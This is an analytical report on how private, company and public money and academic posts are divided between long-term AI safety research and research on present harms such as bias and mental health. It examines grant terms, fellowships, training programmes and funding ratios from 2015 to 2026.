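In October 2026, NVIDIA announced by far the largest offer in company-sponsored safety research, all of it in computing rather than cash. The company values the computing at $50 million a year for five years and will supply it through cloud providers in Britain. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had not yet chosen the providers or agreed terms with them. Until it does, nobody can say how much the gift will cost NVIDIA, and the figure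 could be well under $250 million.

The beneficiaries of NVIDIA's $250 million donation include Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD, led from Oxford, and SOFAIR, led from University College London. The government had already promised the two laboratories up to £60 million (about $80 million) over six years. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that most of the computing will go to the wider British safety community and that NVIDIA has not said how much each laboratory will get. Imperial did not tell its student newspaper which projects or departments would benefit (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026).

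A laboratory that receives computing still needs other money to pay the people who will use it. It is also unclear how much of the work will be about safety. BOLD studies how to build systems that keep learning and adapting, and SOFAIR develops open AI architectures. This work could make AI safer, but it could also just make AI more capable, and the headline figure includes all of their computing as safety research.

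NVIDIA has commercial reasons to support the programme. Researchers in it will develop repeatable tests for AI agents, partly using NVIDIA's agent-security technologies, OpenShell and Sentry. If those tests become standard, NVIDIA's approach will have an early advantage over its rivals'.

Smaller companies also sponsor research close to their own business. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has set aside $5 million for research on subjects such as models that detect when they are being tested. The money can cover researchers' time, the cost of using commercial models, and the time of Mercor's experts. Start-ups that sell AI training data, as Mercor does, may not apply. Mace AI, which tests AI agents for customers, is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for one year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026). The student's laboratory develops methods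 for evaluating agents, and Mace's chief scientist says that people outside the company should be able to scrutinise such methods.

### Grants on mental health and teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI opened a call for research on AI and mental health, offering up to $2 million in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Researchers had less than three weeks to apply, and more than 1,000 did, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). If every grant were for the full $100,000, about one applicant in fifty could have received one.

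OpenAI followed with a larger call in September 2026, offering $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) allows up to $1 million per project and lists friendships, family relationships, self-esteem and the design of safeguards among its priorities. The company funds both programmes separately from the OpenAI Foundation.

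Some of this is fairness research, though it isn't labelled that way. OpenAI (2025) suggested studying whether safeguards work for people who use slang or speak languages with little training data, and whether a model's advice reflects the stigma of mental illness. The call for research on teenagers covers differences by culture and income. But neither call lists hiring, lending, policing or the effect of AI on jobs. Researchers on those subjects can seek funding from Humanity AI's members, though its open call excludes projects that are mainly research.

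The table sets the two kinds of programme side by side.

| Programme | Sum | Who pays | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Four AI companies, three foundations and Tallinn | Long-term safety |
| Superalignment grants | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Long-term safety |
| Multi-agent call | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind and partners | Long-term safety |
| Gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | OpenAI | Long-term safety |
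| Mercor's fund | $5 million | Mercor | Long-term safety |
| British computing | $250 million in kind | NVIDIA | Mainly the safety and security of AI agents |
| Mental health grants | Up to $2 million | OpenAI | Present harms |
| Teenage development grants | $5 million | OpenAI | Present harms |

Excluding NVIDIA's computing, the long-term programmes total about $42 million, six times as much as the two programmes on present harms. The gap is smaller when only the companies' own money is counted, because other donors supplied part of the $42 million. Schmidt or his foundation helped pay for three of the five programmes.

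The companies share most of their long-term safety programmes with foundations or a government. OpenAI runs its calls for research on present harms without partners, although the findings from those calls could damage it most. A regulator or jury could use a paper showing that ChatGPT makes teenagers lonelier as evidence against the company, while a paper on how groups of agents collude would not implicate any particular company.

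### What the terms allow

| Term | OpenAI, teenagers | OpenAI, mental health | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Researcher, with OpenAI's priorities as a guide | Researcher, with OpenAI's examples as a guide | Researcher, within the sponsors' agenda |
| Who selects | OpenAI's own experts and advisers | OpenAI's own researchers and experts | The sponsors |
| Access to company models or data | None promised | None promised | None promised |
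| Publication | Encouraged but optional | A paper is one possible result | Not stated |
| Reports to the sponsor | Update in early 2027, then a final report | Not stated | Yearly, if Schmidt Sciences pays |
| Ownership of results | Not stated | Not stated | Normally the researcher's side, if Schmidt Sciences pays |

The final agreements may add terms to those in the calls. OpenAI says grantees must accept whatever conditions come with the award. In the multi-agent call, whichever sponsor funds a project may attach its own limits. A professor might therefore not learn who owns the results until after winning a grant.

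OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers are somewhere between a gift and a contract. The company doesn't ask to see papers before publication, which a contract might require, but it does want a final report and, where appropriate, early findings. It could use these to fix a dangerous fault months before a journal would have published the study, and also to prepare its defence.

Making publication optional is a bigger weakness. OpenAI lets grantees publish awkward findings and strongly encourages all of them to publish, but if a grantee quietly drops an unwelcome result, only OpenAI will have the report. Requiring every grantee to post their results within, say, a year would prevent this with almost no downside.

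### How a sponsor can shape an honest study

A psychologist who wants to know whether chatbots make teenagers lonely could follow 2,000 teenagers for two years and compare the heavy users with the rest. Alternatively, she could test whether a new safeguard makes ChatGPT more likely to suggest talking to a friend.

Both proposals fit OpenAI's call on teenagers, but the safeguard study fits better. OpenAI may give preference to research involving ChatGPT, and it scores proposals on whether their findings could guide products and how well they complement its internal research. The safeguard study would also have some results by early 2027, when the two-year study would barely have begun.

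She proposes the safeguard study and wins funding. She finds that ChatGPT now suggests talking to a friend in 60 per cent of conversations with lonely teenagers, up from 20 per cent. The result is correct, and when she publishes it, newspapers report that ChatGPT is getting safer, although nobody has found out whether it makes teenagers lonely.

Access to data can have a similar effect. She might next ask OpenAI for the records of its teenage users, to count how many have received a harmful reply. If there were 10,000 of them, and 2,000 had said they were adults and got the adult version, OpenAI could identify only the 8,000 who gave their real age. If 2 per cent of those 8,000 and 10 per cent of the other 2,000 had received a harmful reply, the true figure would be 360 teenagers, or 3.6 per cent, but she would report 2 per cent because she would see only the first group.

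Nobody in this example has lied or censored anything, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the gap, since it cannot easily identify teenagers who claim to be adults. A careful paper would mention the missing users, but its author could not say how much they matter.

OpenAI has taken some precautions. It lists the effects of different patterns of use among its subjects, so the two-year study would be eligible. It also scores proposals on whether people could trust the results, including results that AI companies would dislike. This criterion will help if the selection panel, which consists of OpenAI's own experts and advisers, takes it seriously.

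### Disclosure

OpenAI requires applicants for the teenage grants to declare industry funding and other conflicts of interest to the company. Readers also need to know about the researchers' ties to OpenAI, but the call does not require grantees to name their sponsor when they publish. Many journals and conferences do require this.

Pooled funds make disclosure less informative. Researchers who acknowledge the AI Safety Fund in a paper have named their funder correctly, but readers must look the fund up to learn that OpenAI and Google helped pay for it. The Alignment Project lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its backers but doesn't publish how much each gave. Because pooling protects researchers from any one donor, the solution is probably to keep pooled funds and name their donors in the papers they support.

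Donated computing is even easier to overlook, because a laboratory might use it for every experiment in a paper and have no grant to declare. Abdalla and Abdalla's proposal that all researchers publish their full funding history would reveal these donations only if researchers counted computing as funding.

### The case for company money

Supporters of these programmes can say that the work is often impossible without them. Only the companies have their newest models before release, the internals of those models, and the records of how people use them. Large experiments also need more computing than most universities can afford. NVIDIA's offer is worth about $50 million a year, while the government's funding for BOLD and SOFAIR is about $13 million. A researcher who refuses all company help may have to study old or small models, and the results may not apply to the models people use.

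This is a good argument for accepting computing power from companies and for working with them on problems like collusion between AI agents. It is less convincing for research on models that anyone can download and examine without permission.

Most of these programmes do not offer researchers access to company data. OpenAI's calls on teenagers and mental health provide money, which a foundation could also provide, but do not promise the usage records that only OpenAI has. Applicants for the teenage grants must show that they can recruit or reach the people they want to study. The mental health call lists datasets from researchers among the results that could inform OpenAI's safety work.

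Yochai Benkler's 2019 proposal for public funding and compulsory data sharing addresses this more directly. Under it, the psychologist could run her two-year study with public money and check it against OpenAI's records, and OpenAI would have no say in the research question.

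## Academic posts and routes into them, 2015 to 2026

Few professors in either field have its name in their job title. A university usually hires someone as a computer scientist, philosopher or lawyer, and that person then decides to study how to control advanced AI or whom today's systems harm. Professors have the most secure posts. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and centre staff mostly depend on grants or fellowships, and many will need another job within a few years.

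### Long-term safety posts

In May 2024 the *People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, listed a typical mixture of professors, staff, research fellows and visiting scholars. Russell teaches in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and he would presumably keep that post if the centre ran out of money. A research fellow would have to leave, as researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute did when Oxford closed it.

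The *Our People* page of Stanford's Center for AI Safety lists the centre's own team, including an executive director and a head of industry partnerships, separately from "affiliated faculty" in departments such as computer science, aeronautics and management science. A list of affiliates can make a centre look larger than it is, because an affiliated professor may spend little time on its subject.

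The table gives examples from universities with well-known groups. "Professorship" includes tenure-track posts, in which the university decides after a trial period, often about six years, whether to keep the person permanently.

| University or city | Example | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell, computer science | Professorship |
| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group | Professorship |
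| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer, who works on cooperation between AI systems | Professorship |
| Johns Hopkins | Gillian Hadfield, alignment and governance | Endowed chair |
| Toronto | Roger Grosse, computer science | Professorship |
| Montreal | Yoshua Bengio, computer science | Professorship |
| Oxford | Raphaël Millière, philosophy | Professorship |
| Oxford | Fazl Barez, who works on interpretability | Senior research post |
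| Cambridge | Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Mostly grant-funded |
| Tübingen | Maksym Andriushchenko's alignment group | Post at a research institute |

Johns Hopkins is unusual in having a chair with "alignment" in its title. At Oxford, Millière and Barez both appear under "AI safety" in the university's *Find An Expert* directory, which journalists use to find interviewees. Millière belongs to the Institute for Ethics in AI, which grew out of Schwarzman's gift, and Barez's keywords include AI ethics. Sorting Oxford's researchers by the name of their institute would put at least one of the two in the wrong field.

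### Present-harms posts

Present-harms researchers hold permanent posts in more kinds of department. Yochai Benkler is a law professor at Harvard, Shannon Vallor a philosopher at Edinburgh and Lauren Klein a professor of English and data science at Emory. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin teaches in Princeton's department of African American studies. Computer science departments hire them too. For example, the conference page *Speakers and panelists* describes Sanmi Koyejo as an associate professor at Stanford who runs a trustworthy AI laboratory there and is president of Black in AI.

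Information schools, which grew out of the training of librarians and now study how people use data, are another common home. One recently advertised a tenure-track post in data curation and "responsible data science", according to CRA's *Tenure-Track Faculty in Data Curation & Responsible Data Science (Open Rank)*. (CRA is the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments.)

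This spread gives the field some protection. If computer science departments lost interest in fairness, a law professor who writes about automated benefit decisions would still have a job. But it also scatters the professors, and a sociologist who is the only person in the department working on AI has to look elsewhere for collaborators and someone to run experiments.

Posts below the level of professor are no more secure than those in long-term safety. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at Osnabrück in Germany, runs a group on the ethics and critical theories of AI. His *We're hiring! Open Positions in the Ethics and Critical Theories of AI* announced jobs for a postdoc, doctoral students and student assistants, as well as an interim professorship, whose holder does a professor's work for a limited time.

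### What the counts cover

No count of academic posts seems to cover both fields with comparable definitions. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) and *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* (AcademicJobs) give figures for computer science adverts, and *AI in the philosophy job market* (Lassiter, 2026) gives figures for philosophy adverts. The nearest thing to a list of safety professors is *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* (80,000 Hours).

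| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | August to mid-November 2023 | Tenure-track computer science posts, mostly American | 21% in AI |
| AcademicJobs | 2026 hiring season | Tenure-track computer science posts in the US | 29% in AI |
| Lassiter | 2025 | Philosophy adverts that mention AI or related terms | 16% |
| 80,000 Hours | February 2025 | Possible doctoral supervisors in alignment and safety | 59 numbered rows |

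Wills's method shows why these surveys cannot separate the two fields. He counts each job once and divides it among the topics in the advert, so a post open to specialists in fairness, robotics, security or databases counts as a quarter of a job for each. He then puts "AI ethics/fairness/explainability" and "responsible AI" in the AI group with machine learning, "social implications" in a second group and "social justice" in a third. AI safety is not on his list of topics, which suggests that few if any departments were asking for it by name in 2023.

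AI's share of posts reached a record in 2026, but the number of AI posts probably fell slightly because there were fewer posts overall. AcademicJobs reports 588 posts in 2026, a third fewer than in 2024, but does not name the study behind its figures. The drop is consistent with Wills's total of 879 for the 2024 season. Applying the two percentages to these totals gives about 185 AI posts in the 2024 season and 171 in 2026.

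Something similar happened in philosophy. Lassiter used a language model to search the adverts on PhilJobs, the main English-language job site for philosophers. About 1 per cent mentioned AI in 2013 and 16 per cent in 2025. A commenter quoted in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* pointed out from Lassiter's charts that the share has risen since 2023 because the total number of jobs fell, while the number mentioning AI hardly changed. The increase since 2013 is much too large to explain this way.

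Lassiter checked the results for errors and found that about 11 per cent of the adverts he counted probably had little to do with AI. He estimates that the search missed 100 to 280 relevant adverts over the whole period. These mostly used terms such as "algorithmic fairness" and "trustworthy AI", so the count is probably a little less complete for present harms than for other AI topics.

Among the AI adverts in philosophy, tenure-track posts have outnumbered fixed-term ones in every full year since 2016. *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, the version of Lassiter's analysis on the news site Daily Nous, opens with the site editor's view that much of the hiring is "catch-up", as AI becomes an ordinary branch of applied philosophy like bioethics. Readers also suggested external funding and student demand as reasons. Student demand would make the jobs fairly safe, since it would continue after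 a grant ended.

The 80,000 Hours list is useful to students looking for a supervisor, but it is too broad to measure the size of the field. It includes Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, Ellie Pavlick at Brown and David Bau at Northeastern, who study the internal workings of models. Fairness researchers use some of the same methods, and a professor can supervise a safety thesis well without working mainly on safety.

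Individual adverts give a better idea of what universities want. In 2025 Johns Hopkins advertised tenure-track engineering posts on the job board of ACM, the main society for computer scientists. The university had a track for AI policy and wanted people for research clusters including "People, Policy, Governance, and Ethics of AI" and "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems". The second name could refer to long-term safety or, just as easily, to self-driving cars. PhilJobs carried a tenure-track post with the specialism "AI Ethics or Safety", which left the choice to the hiring committee. In May 2026 one group of computer science adverts on AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* had four tags for machine learning, one for accountability, transparency and ethics, and one for security and trustworthy AI.

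None of these adverts is only for someone who works on controlling very capable AI, and several list ethics or responsible data science. The sample is far too small to give a ratio, but it suggests that a long-term safety researcher will usually have to apply for a broader post and persuade the committee that their work fits.

### A shrinking market for professors

Computer science departments that award doctorates in the United States and Canada had 6.6 per cent fewer assistant professors and 5.4 per cent fewer full professors in 2025 than in 2024, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. New computer science doctorates rose by 16 per cent to a record 1,351, so more people were competing for the posts.

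The fall may not last, because the departments expected to hire new assistant professors within a year equal to about 11.5 per cent of the number they have now. But CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that roughly a quarter of attempted tenure-track hires failed.

Universities' enthusiasm for AI does not necessarily help either field. In September 2026 Harvard's science departments were starting at least five AI-related searches during a hiring freeze. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the departments want people who will apply AI to subjects such as the life sciences. The dean had told department heads that themed searches were probably their only chance of new posts within a year. Researchers who study what is wrong with AI probably could not benefit from these searches.

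Britain's Turing AI Fellowships, which support individual researchers, have a similar emphasis. In November 2026 UKRI (2026), the government's research funding body, announced 20 new fellows with more than £39 million in funding, an average of nearly £2 million each. Three of the fellowships are meant to bring leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 are for experts in other subjects, including an economic historian who will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills. One fellow, a physicist, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI, and another works on the safety of nuclear reactors.

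### Doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships

A future professor in either field usually takes the same steps as any other academic:

1. The student finds a professor willing to supervise the thesis and applies to that university's doctoral programme.
2. The university, the professor's grants or an outside fellowship pays the student for about four to six years.
3. After the doctorate, the researcher takes one or more postdoctoral posts, each typically lasting one to three years.
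4. A department hires the researcher on the tenure track, if a suitable post exists.
5. The department reviews the work and grants tenure or ends the appointment.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of people with doctorates get permanent academic posts, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. That figure covers all subjects, and many computer scientists never want an academic career.

An outside fellowship matters most at the second step, because students with their own funding can choose a topic their supervisor has no grant for. Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in AI this way in 2018. The Future of Life Institute created fellowships, named after the cryptocurrency donor Vitalik Buterin, for doctoral students and postdocs who work on "AI existential safety". It also runs a network of professors, who can get money for students and whose names help applicants find a supervisor.

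In autumn 2026 the institute paused applications for its doctoral fellowship while it reassessed the programme, according to Manifund. Students hoping to start in 2027 will have to rely on their university or a supervisor's grants, even though Coefficient Giving is spending more than ever. The field is short of doctoral support, not of money in general. Donors who think transformative AI may arrive within three years may hesitate to fund a doctorate, which takes about five.

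Companies fund some students directly, as Mace AI does at the University of Virginia. In UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026), the company's chief scientist says that universities produce ideas the company could not come up with alone. But a second-year doctoral student cannot safely plan a thesis around a one-year gift, even a renewable one.

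Some programmes are for people who already have a doctorate. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050, which began in 2022, funds early-career and senior academics to work on problems that must be solved for AI to have a good outcome by 2050, a scope broad enough to include both fields. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences is also recruiting up to three fellows for 2027 at $160,000 each, with alignment and interpretability among its priorities. They will work at the foundation's AI institute, so the post may lead to a career in grantmaking as easily as to a professorship.

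Present-harms research also has fellowships, though they are less often named after the field. BRAID places academics with outside organisations, and Data & Society and Mozilla have hosted fellows. Many young researchers relied on general schemes such as the NSF postdoctoral fellowship that Maddy Jalbert lost in 2025. No single donor can pause these schemes for a strategic review, though an unfriendly government can cut them for everyone.

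### Mentoring programmes and career grants

People can also enter long-term safety research by a faster route outside universities. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

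MATS matches each fellow with an experienced researcher for a few months of full-time work on a project. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, according to the Coefficient Giving chief executive's letter of March 2026. A fellow who does well may leave with a paper and a reference from someone at a leading AI company, which would take years to get through a doctorate.

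MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. That is high for a training programme, but it is unclear how much of it is due to MATS, since the people it selects were probably capable and determined enough to find a job in the field anyway. A fairer test would check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in safety jobs. The source is also not neutral, since Coefficient Giving funds MATS and the wife of Coefficient Giving's chief executive works at MATS, as the letter discloses.

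According to the letter, MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. MATS therefore trains people well for jobs outside universities. It may draw some of them away from a doctorate, though others use it to find out whether they want one.

Career grants pay people to change fields without joining any programme. Until September 2026 Coefficient Giving ran its own scheme, which it then handed over to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Manifund describes three of BlueDot's grants:

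| Grant | Amount | Time to apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | About 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| Career transition | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days on average |
| Seed, for new projects | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 45 minutes | About 4 weeks |

All three cover biosecurity as well as AI safety. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, not counting the seed grants. The average is about $7,200, so most must have been small grants for a project, a trip or an event. A career transition grant is a much bigger commitment. It could support a software engineer through a year of safety research, and the application form takes 45 minutes.

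The grant creates no post, so when the year ends the engineer must find an employer or another grant, and may by then have lost touch with their old profession. Like much of the field, BlueDot depends on Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million in general support in 2025.

Other funders do similar work. Halcyon Futures offers up to $500,000 for a career transition and says it has supported 200 of them. In September 2026, the German foundation Global Technology Risk committed €50 million over three to seven years to support new organisations and people at any career stage. The older Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, many to individuals, but made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals.

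Nothing on this scale seems to exist for present-harms research. Humanity AI's open call was for non-profit organisations, so a lawyer or nurse who wanted to spend a year studying biased software would have needed an organisation to apply. The field relies more on people who already have a profession and bring AI into it. This route is cheaper and leaves them a profession to return to, but it is slow and favours people whose employers give them the time.

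### Why people leave universities

Companies can pay far more than universities. The University of British Columbia's *Assistant Professor Research (up to 2 positions)* (2026) offers new assistant professors of computer science C$180,000 to C$230,000, a high salary by academic standards, for jobs starting in July 2027. Coefficient Giving writes that safety researchers at big AI companies can earn "millions of dollars a year", and it is considering higher pay for its own staff for this reason. It also expects to help other safety organisations pay more. If it does, universities will have to compete on salary with non-profits as well as companies.

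Access to computing and unreleased models also affects where researchers work. Samuel Bowman built an alignment research group at New York University and then went to Anthropic. Among people who had been at Russell's centre, Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac had become assistant professors by 2024, and Alex Turner was working on alignment at Google DeepMind. The centre's former director of partnerships had started a doctorate at Oxford.

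Present-harms researchers can also earn more at companies, many of which employ people to test products for bias. But after Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell, researchers who mainly study the harm done by large AI companies have good reason to be wary of working for one. The salaries in the millions are for people who can make advanced models behave as intended, so company pay is probably a stronger draw in long-term safety.

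The flow of new graduates is less one-sided than these cases suggest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. The report also describes the share going to industry as flat, which is hard to reconcile with that growth. If 70 of every 100 graduates had gone to industry before, and all 22 additional graduates stayed in academia, industry's share would have fallen to 57 per cent. Many of those who stayed may also be postdocs who will leave later.

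Some people avoid the choice by holding two posts. Anca Dragan directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at Berkeley. Stephen Casper was a doctoral student in MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group while attached to Britain's AI Security Institute. A joint post gives students contact with people who work on the newest models. It also puts people who might otherwise criticise a company from outside on its payroll.

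### Why people stay

The main attraction of a professorship is tenure, which lets a researcher spend ten years on an unfashionable problem or criticise a powerful company without losing the job. Professors also train students, and supervising a dozen doctoral students may influence a young field more than any paper.

An analysis reported by Higher Ed Dive (2026) found that the share of US academic staff in full-time tenured or tenure-track posts fell from 53 per cent in 1987 to 32 per cent in 2023. Oklahoma's governor ended tenure at all but two of the state's public universities, and Kentucky's legislature passed a bill letting universities lay off tenured professors for financial reasons, according to Finding Equilibrium's *Spring Job Market, Fall Enrollment, Tenure Bans, Trust in Higher Ed…and More*. The loss of tenure is a bigger threat to present-harms researchers than to long-term safety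 researchers, because present-harms researchers are more likely to study a state's own police or welfare software and the federal government has already singled out their subject for cuts.

Even where tenure is secure, it protects only the professor. When a grant ends early, the laboratory's postdoc may still lose their job.

Nobody seems to have studied whether tenure committees give credit for work on long-term AI safety or on AI bias and harm. The Computing Research Association set up a group in 2024 to examine hiring, promotion and tenure. The group produced *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), but it covers computing researchers in general.

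Where the two fields publish may affect how easily their researchers win promotion. Nearly all the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study came from the big general conferences, which computer science departments respect. A committee can promote someone who publishes there as a good machine-learning researcher without taking a position on whether AI might escape control. Ethics papers more often appear at specialist meetings such as FAccT, and a committee in law or sociology may not know how much weight to give a conference paper, since those subjects judge people mainly by articles and books.

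Both fields also produce work that fits no academic category. A present-harms researcher may spend a year helping a city audit its welfare software, and a safety researcher may publish an influential argument on an internet forum. Until they have tenure, both are probably better off writing the kinds of papers their departments already value.

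## How the sums compare

Long-term safety research now gets much more private money than present-harms research, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times what Humanity AI's ten foundations have pledged per year on average. Other reasonable ways of counting the same announcements give ratios from below 1:1 to about 50:1.

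### A sample of federal grants

Only one study seems to have sorted American public grants for AI research by topic. The Federation of American Scientists studied grants that NSF's computing directorate made in the fiscal years 2018 to 2022, in four steps:

1. It searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which found about 1,000 grants a year.
2. It drew 100 of them at random for each year.
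3. Its analysts read each title and abstract, set aside the grants that were not about AI, and gave the rest a main purpose and sometimes a second or third.
4. They worked out what share of the AI money went to each main purpose.

Robustness received about 6 per cent of the money, and interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each. Privacy's share rose from under 1 per cent in 2018 to over 6 per cent in 2022, although the study's summary gives the 2022 figure as about 5 per cent.

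A share of 2 per cent rests on very few grants. Many of the 100 abstracts sampled each year were not about AI. If 60 were, and the grants were of equal size, 2 per cent would mean about six fairness grants in five years, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. A sample of 60 would contain no fairness grant in almost a third of years. The analysts found no trend in fairness funding, but they would probably have missed even a doubling.

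The gap between robustness and fairness is probably real, since robustness's 6 per cent would mean about 18 grants, but it is weak evidence about funding for long-term safety. The study's example of robustness research is a project to stop an image-recognition model from learning spurious patterns, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. This work is useful, but few people would call it research on controlling very capable AI. Silva and Oduro accepted only 27 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety. If the same share of the robustness money went to long-term safety, that would be about 1.6 per cent of the total, slightly less than the share for fairness.

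The sample also misses some research on present harms. A different part of NSF would probably have funded a sociologist's study of a welfare algorithm, and the fairness category covers only work on making models less biased. Privacy is a separate category, and counting it as a present harm would put research on present harms at about 8 per cent in 2022, ahead of robustness.

NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI when the study came out. At that level, 2 per cent for fairness would be $16 million a year, and 6 per cent for robustness would be $48 million. Both sums are probably too high, because the $800 million includes directorates the study did not sample. Even so, $16 million is almost five times what NSF spent each year on its programme with Amazon, which suggests most fairness researchers got their federal money through ordinary grants.

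### The totals

The table lists the main totals for private money, most of which measure different things.

| Source | Period | Sum | Scope | Commitment or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building | Commitments |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same | Expected commitments |
| Manifund, for Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409 million | Two of the foundation's funds | Published grants |
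| Manifund, for 13 funders | 2025 | About $566 million | Long-term safety | Mostly grants, some estimates |
| Manifund, for 13 funders | 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Long-term safety | Mostly forecasts |
| MacArthur Foundation, for Humanity AI | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security | Pledge |
| Mellon Foundation, for Humanity AI's pooled fund | 2026 | $18 million | The same five areas | $8 million awarded, $10 million set aside for the open call |
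| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | $50 million | Community non-profits; research in neither field | Awards |

The two totals for 13 funders come from adding up Manifund's rows. Nobody seems to publish a similar list for present harms, so that side of the comparison omits more funders. For example, the Knight Foundation announced in May 2023 that it would spend $30 million on an institute for ethical technology at Georgetown University, and that money is not part of Humanity AI.

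Broader totals for "ethical AI" can overstate the funding for research on AI bias and harm. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that foundations had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI, but it included donors who wanted AI to discover drugs or help charities. The McGovern Foundation's $40 million for non-profits that use AI and data science might help many people without funding any research on bias.

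### How the ratio moves

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. The table compares it with Coefficient Giving's commitments in several ways.

| Comparison | Long-term safety | Present harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, against an average year of the pledge | $1,000 million | $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| 2025, against an average year of the pledge | $351 million | $100 million | 3.5 to 1 |
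| 2025, counting promises in full when made | $351 million | $500 million | 0.7 to 1 |
| 2025 and 2026 together, counted the same way | $1,351 million | $500 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2026, without advocacy, education and arts | $1,000 million | $19 million | 53 to 1 |
| The same, without four large grants outside universities | $692 million | $19 million | 36 to 1 |

The 10 to 1 figure slightly understates funding for work on present harms, because it spreads Humanity AI's pledge over five years but counts all of Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants in 2026, including $68 million for Epoch AI that has to last three years. If every commitment is counted in full when it was made, donors committed more to work on present harms than to long-term safety in 2025.

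Much of Humanity AI's money will not pay for research, however. The coalition has not said how it will divide the $500 million, but most of the first $8 million from its pooled fund went to community discussions, advocacy, journalism, art and guidance for colleges. Only three of the recipients that the Mellon Foundation lists were clearly funded for research: AI Now, DAIR and the Partnership on AI. Together they received $1.5 million, or 19 per cent of the $8 million. The same share of an average year's $100 million would be $19 million.

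This sample is also small, and the foundations may spend a larger share of their own grants on research than the pooled fund does. Even if that share were twice as large, the ratio would still be 26 to 1.

Field-building is harder to subtract from the safety total, because Coefficient Giving reports it together with technical research and security. Coefficient Giving's four large recent grants to organisations outside universities (Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute) come to about $308 million. Subtracting these from the expected $1 billion leaves about $692 million. If half of that were field-building, $346 million would remain, and the ratio would be 18 to 1.

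But removing independent laboratories from only one side biases the result. DAIR and AI Now are not universities either, so applying the rule to both sides would leave none of the pooled fund's named grants in the present-harms column. The fairest comparison of research funding therefore includes Resolution, Redwood, DAIR and AI Now, and excludes field-building and advocacy. It probably gives a ratio between 20 and 50 to 1.

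The comparison should leave out advocacy if the question is how many people study each problem, but include it if the question is how much money is spent trying to change what AI does to people. A campaign against a faulty benefits system, for example, may do more for claimants than another paper about the system.

### What reaches universities

The gap is much smaller inside universities. Neither side publishes the share that goes to them, so these figures are rough guesses.

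Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical safety research. If all of it had gone to universities, they would have received 11 per cent of the year's $351 million. Some went to other organisations, but universities also won grants outside the call. It seems plausible that universities received 5 to 15 per cent of the year's total, or roughly $20 million to $50 million.

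Universities may not get more in 2026. The largest new grants have gone elsewhere, and the foundation's open calls in November were for training and events. If universities get the same amount as before, their share of the billion will be 2 to 5 per cent.

On the other side, none of the pooled fund's named recipients is a university. Private universities could apply to the Humanity AI open call, and Humanity AI hopes scholars will be among those leading projects, but the projects could not be mainly research. Member foundations also make grants directly, as Mellon did to Emory. If universities get 5 to 20 per cent of the money in an average year, they receive $5 million to $20 million.

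These guesses put the ratio in universities between 1:1 and 10:1, with a middle estimate of about 3:1. Most of the billion dollars for safety is spent outside universities, so a professor of AI ethics who reads that figure may overestimate how much money the safety group in the same building has.

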